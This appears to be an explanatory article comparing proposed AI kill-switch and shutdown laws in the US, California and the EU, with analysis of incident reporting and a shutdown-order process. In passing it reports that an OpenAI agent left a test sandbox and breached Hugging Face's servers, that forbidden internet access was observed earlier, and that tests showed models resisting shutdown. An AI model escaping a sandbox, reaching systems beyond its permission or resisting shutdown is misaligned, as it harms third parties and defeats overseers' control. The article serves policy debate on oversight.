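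A company would have 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Because that last category has no minimum harm, read literally it could require a provider with millions of users to report many trivial cases.

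Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that a covered incident has occurred, the secretary may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. According to Anadolu Agency, the company would carry out the order, and officials would have no switch of their own. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify.

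The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Penalties could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the $500 million revenue test could owe that full amount after 25 days.

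As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will be in a stronger position because House Democrats, who will control the chamber from January, have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

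### Whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach

The breach brought Lieu's bill attention but probably didn't shape its wording, which fits the case badly. The text on Lieu's website has a print date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. News reports generally present the bill as a response to the breach, which OpenAI had admitted two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

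Under the bill, a covered incident has to happen outside red-teaming and "other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. Anadolu Agency doubts that the breach would have triggered the law, because OpenAI's agents were taking part in an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast treats the question as open. One could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the sandbox, because Hugging Face's servers weren't a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define structured testing, so OpenAI could reply that the test was still under way.

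The tests for companies raise more doubts. The bill covers technology that a company offers to others, so it may not cover the unreleased prototype that carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, had been released, but a model released this year has no revenue from last year. The department could count all of a company's models together or change the definition. Otherwise, the newest models would be exempt until the calendar year after their release.

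If the bill had applied, its reporting duty might have helped more than its shutdown power. A team at OpenAI observed forbidden internet access in late May. If that had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the department by mid-June, about a month before the breach.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers need to test whether models resist shutdown without reporting every result as an emergency. But as written, it might also exclude the incidents in UK AISI's and Anthropic's tests. A narrower exclusion could apply only while a test's effects stay inside the test environment.

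### Arguments for and against the bill

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that the government needs clear authority to shut down a system that goes rogue. Moran wants AI development to continue while people remain able to control the technology. In Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* lists the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI among the bill's other supporters.

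The June suspension gives these arguments some support. Anthropic could cut off everybody, but it had no way to cut off only the people the government had named. A law requiring providers to build and maintain narrower controls in advance could spare other customers from being cut off. The government also acted under existing export controls, so an emergency stop can happen without this bill and without its requirement that the action be proportionate.

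In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against a government-mandated kill switch. He says OpenAI's system found security flaws while doing what people had directed it to do, and that this doesn't justify a mandate. He also thinks it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion.

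The bill's text supports his objection about speed. The secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, and must first consult two other officials. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's alert came six days after the attack ended. But companies wouldn't need an order to use the controls the bill requires them to maintain, so his objection applies much more to the government's power than to the technical requirement.

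Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to exceed it. The risk is greater if the minimum is easy to meet on paper. The bill schedules a check only after an emergency order, although the department could investigate at other times. Regular shutdown drills would make it harder for companies to comply only on paper.

He worries about competition because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. Reason compares the situation to that of commercial drones, a market that China came to dominate while American companies faced years of approvals and paperwork. But drone makers had to wait for permission to fly, whereas this bill doesn't require a company to get a licence before it releases a model. Bhargava does expect the shutdown functions to be expensive to build, especially for existing systems that lack them.

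Thierer's most serious objection is that a government that can order a communications technology switched off could use that power against speech. He thinks the First Amendment may stand in the way of such orders. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch, which its backers abandoned partly over such fears. The bill does require proportionate orders, reports to Congress and access to a court. But it would also require companies to be able to suspend accounts that the secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or merely a provider's terms of service. That requirement covers much more than catastrophic harm, and Congress could remove it without weakening the emergency power.

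TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a more practical worry about continuity for businesses that rely on a model. If the secretary took the full five days to answer a request made at the 48-hour deadline, a mistaken shutdown would last at least a week. In that week, at 150 cases a day, the shop's clerks would have to handle 1,050 refund requests without the agent.

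### Other federal bills

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, brought a simpler bill in September, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require any advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and let the company decide whether to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, which requires every senator's consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a committee to study the risks, and Kennedy refused because a study would cause delay.

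Paul's objection blocked the fast track but didn't defeat the bill. Stanciuc (2026) had reported the day before, in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that no AI bill in Congress had a timetable for a vote.

Two House proposals address issues that the AI Kill Switch Act does not. The Frontier Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Because that power covers development, it could apply to a model that nobody outside the company uses. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which its sponsors announced on 9 September, is more relevant to the shop. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidelines on how organisations can track their agents, verify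 who built them and monitor what they do.

### California's order and what followed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains that the order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. It didn't require a kill switch, although some headlines linked it to one. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely.

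The recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, include a shutdown power for the state. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and to lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

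CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and demonstrate that they can shut down their models. The federal bill would only require them to maintain that ability. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the proposed safety testing would also cover training and development, which matters because the summer's incidents happened before release or during tests.

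| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decide on a stop | The company or Homeland Security | The company | The company, or the state if the company can't or won't act |
| When the government can order one | After a covered incident | It can't | Before the harm, if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Status in late November 2026 | In a House committee | Fast track blocked | Legislation drafted but not passed |

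California has no such power yet. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and that he wants it passed before he leaves office. Congress could override parts of that legislation. As introduced, the Frontier Act would stop states from adding requirements on audits and incident reports, though one of its sponsors has since outlined a version that keeps stricter state laws. Broadband Breakfast's account of that restriction doesn't mention shutdown powers, so the effect on California's proposed shutdown power is less clear.

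### The European stop button

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates the system that people use, so its stop requirement is closer to the shop's switch than to a switch for a whole model. The requirement applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. An agent that refunds broken lamps would not normally count as high-risk, but one that ranked the shop's job applicants normally would.

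Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

Under the Act, the "provider" is whoever develops the system and puts it into service under their own name. This may not be the company that supplies the model. If the shop built the hiring agent itself on another company's model, it would probably be both provider and deployer, so it would have to build the stop button too.

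Under Article 26, the shop, as deployer, would have to follow the system's instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. If it had reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It would also have to keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months, so when a vendor runs the agent, the contract has to specify which logs the shop controls.

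These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 14 doesn't specify how the stop button has to work, so a button that only sends the agent a message might look compliant. A deployer that buys a high-risk system should ask which program enforces the stop, and test the stop while the agent is working on a task.
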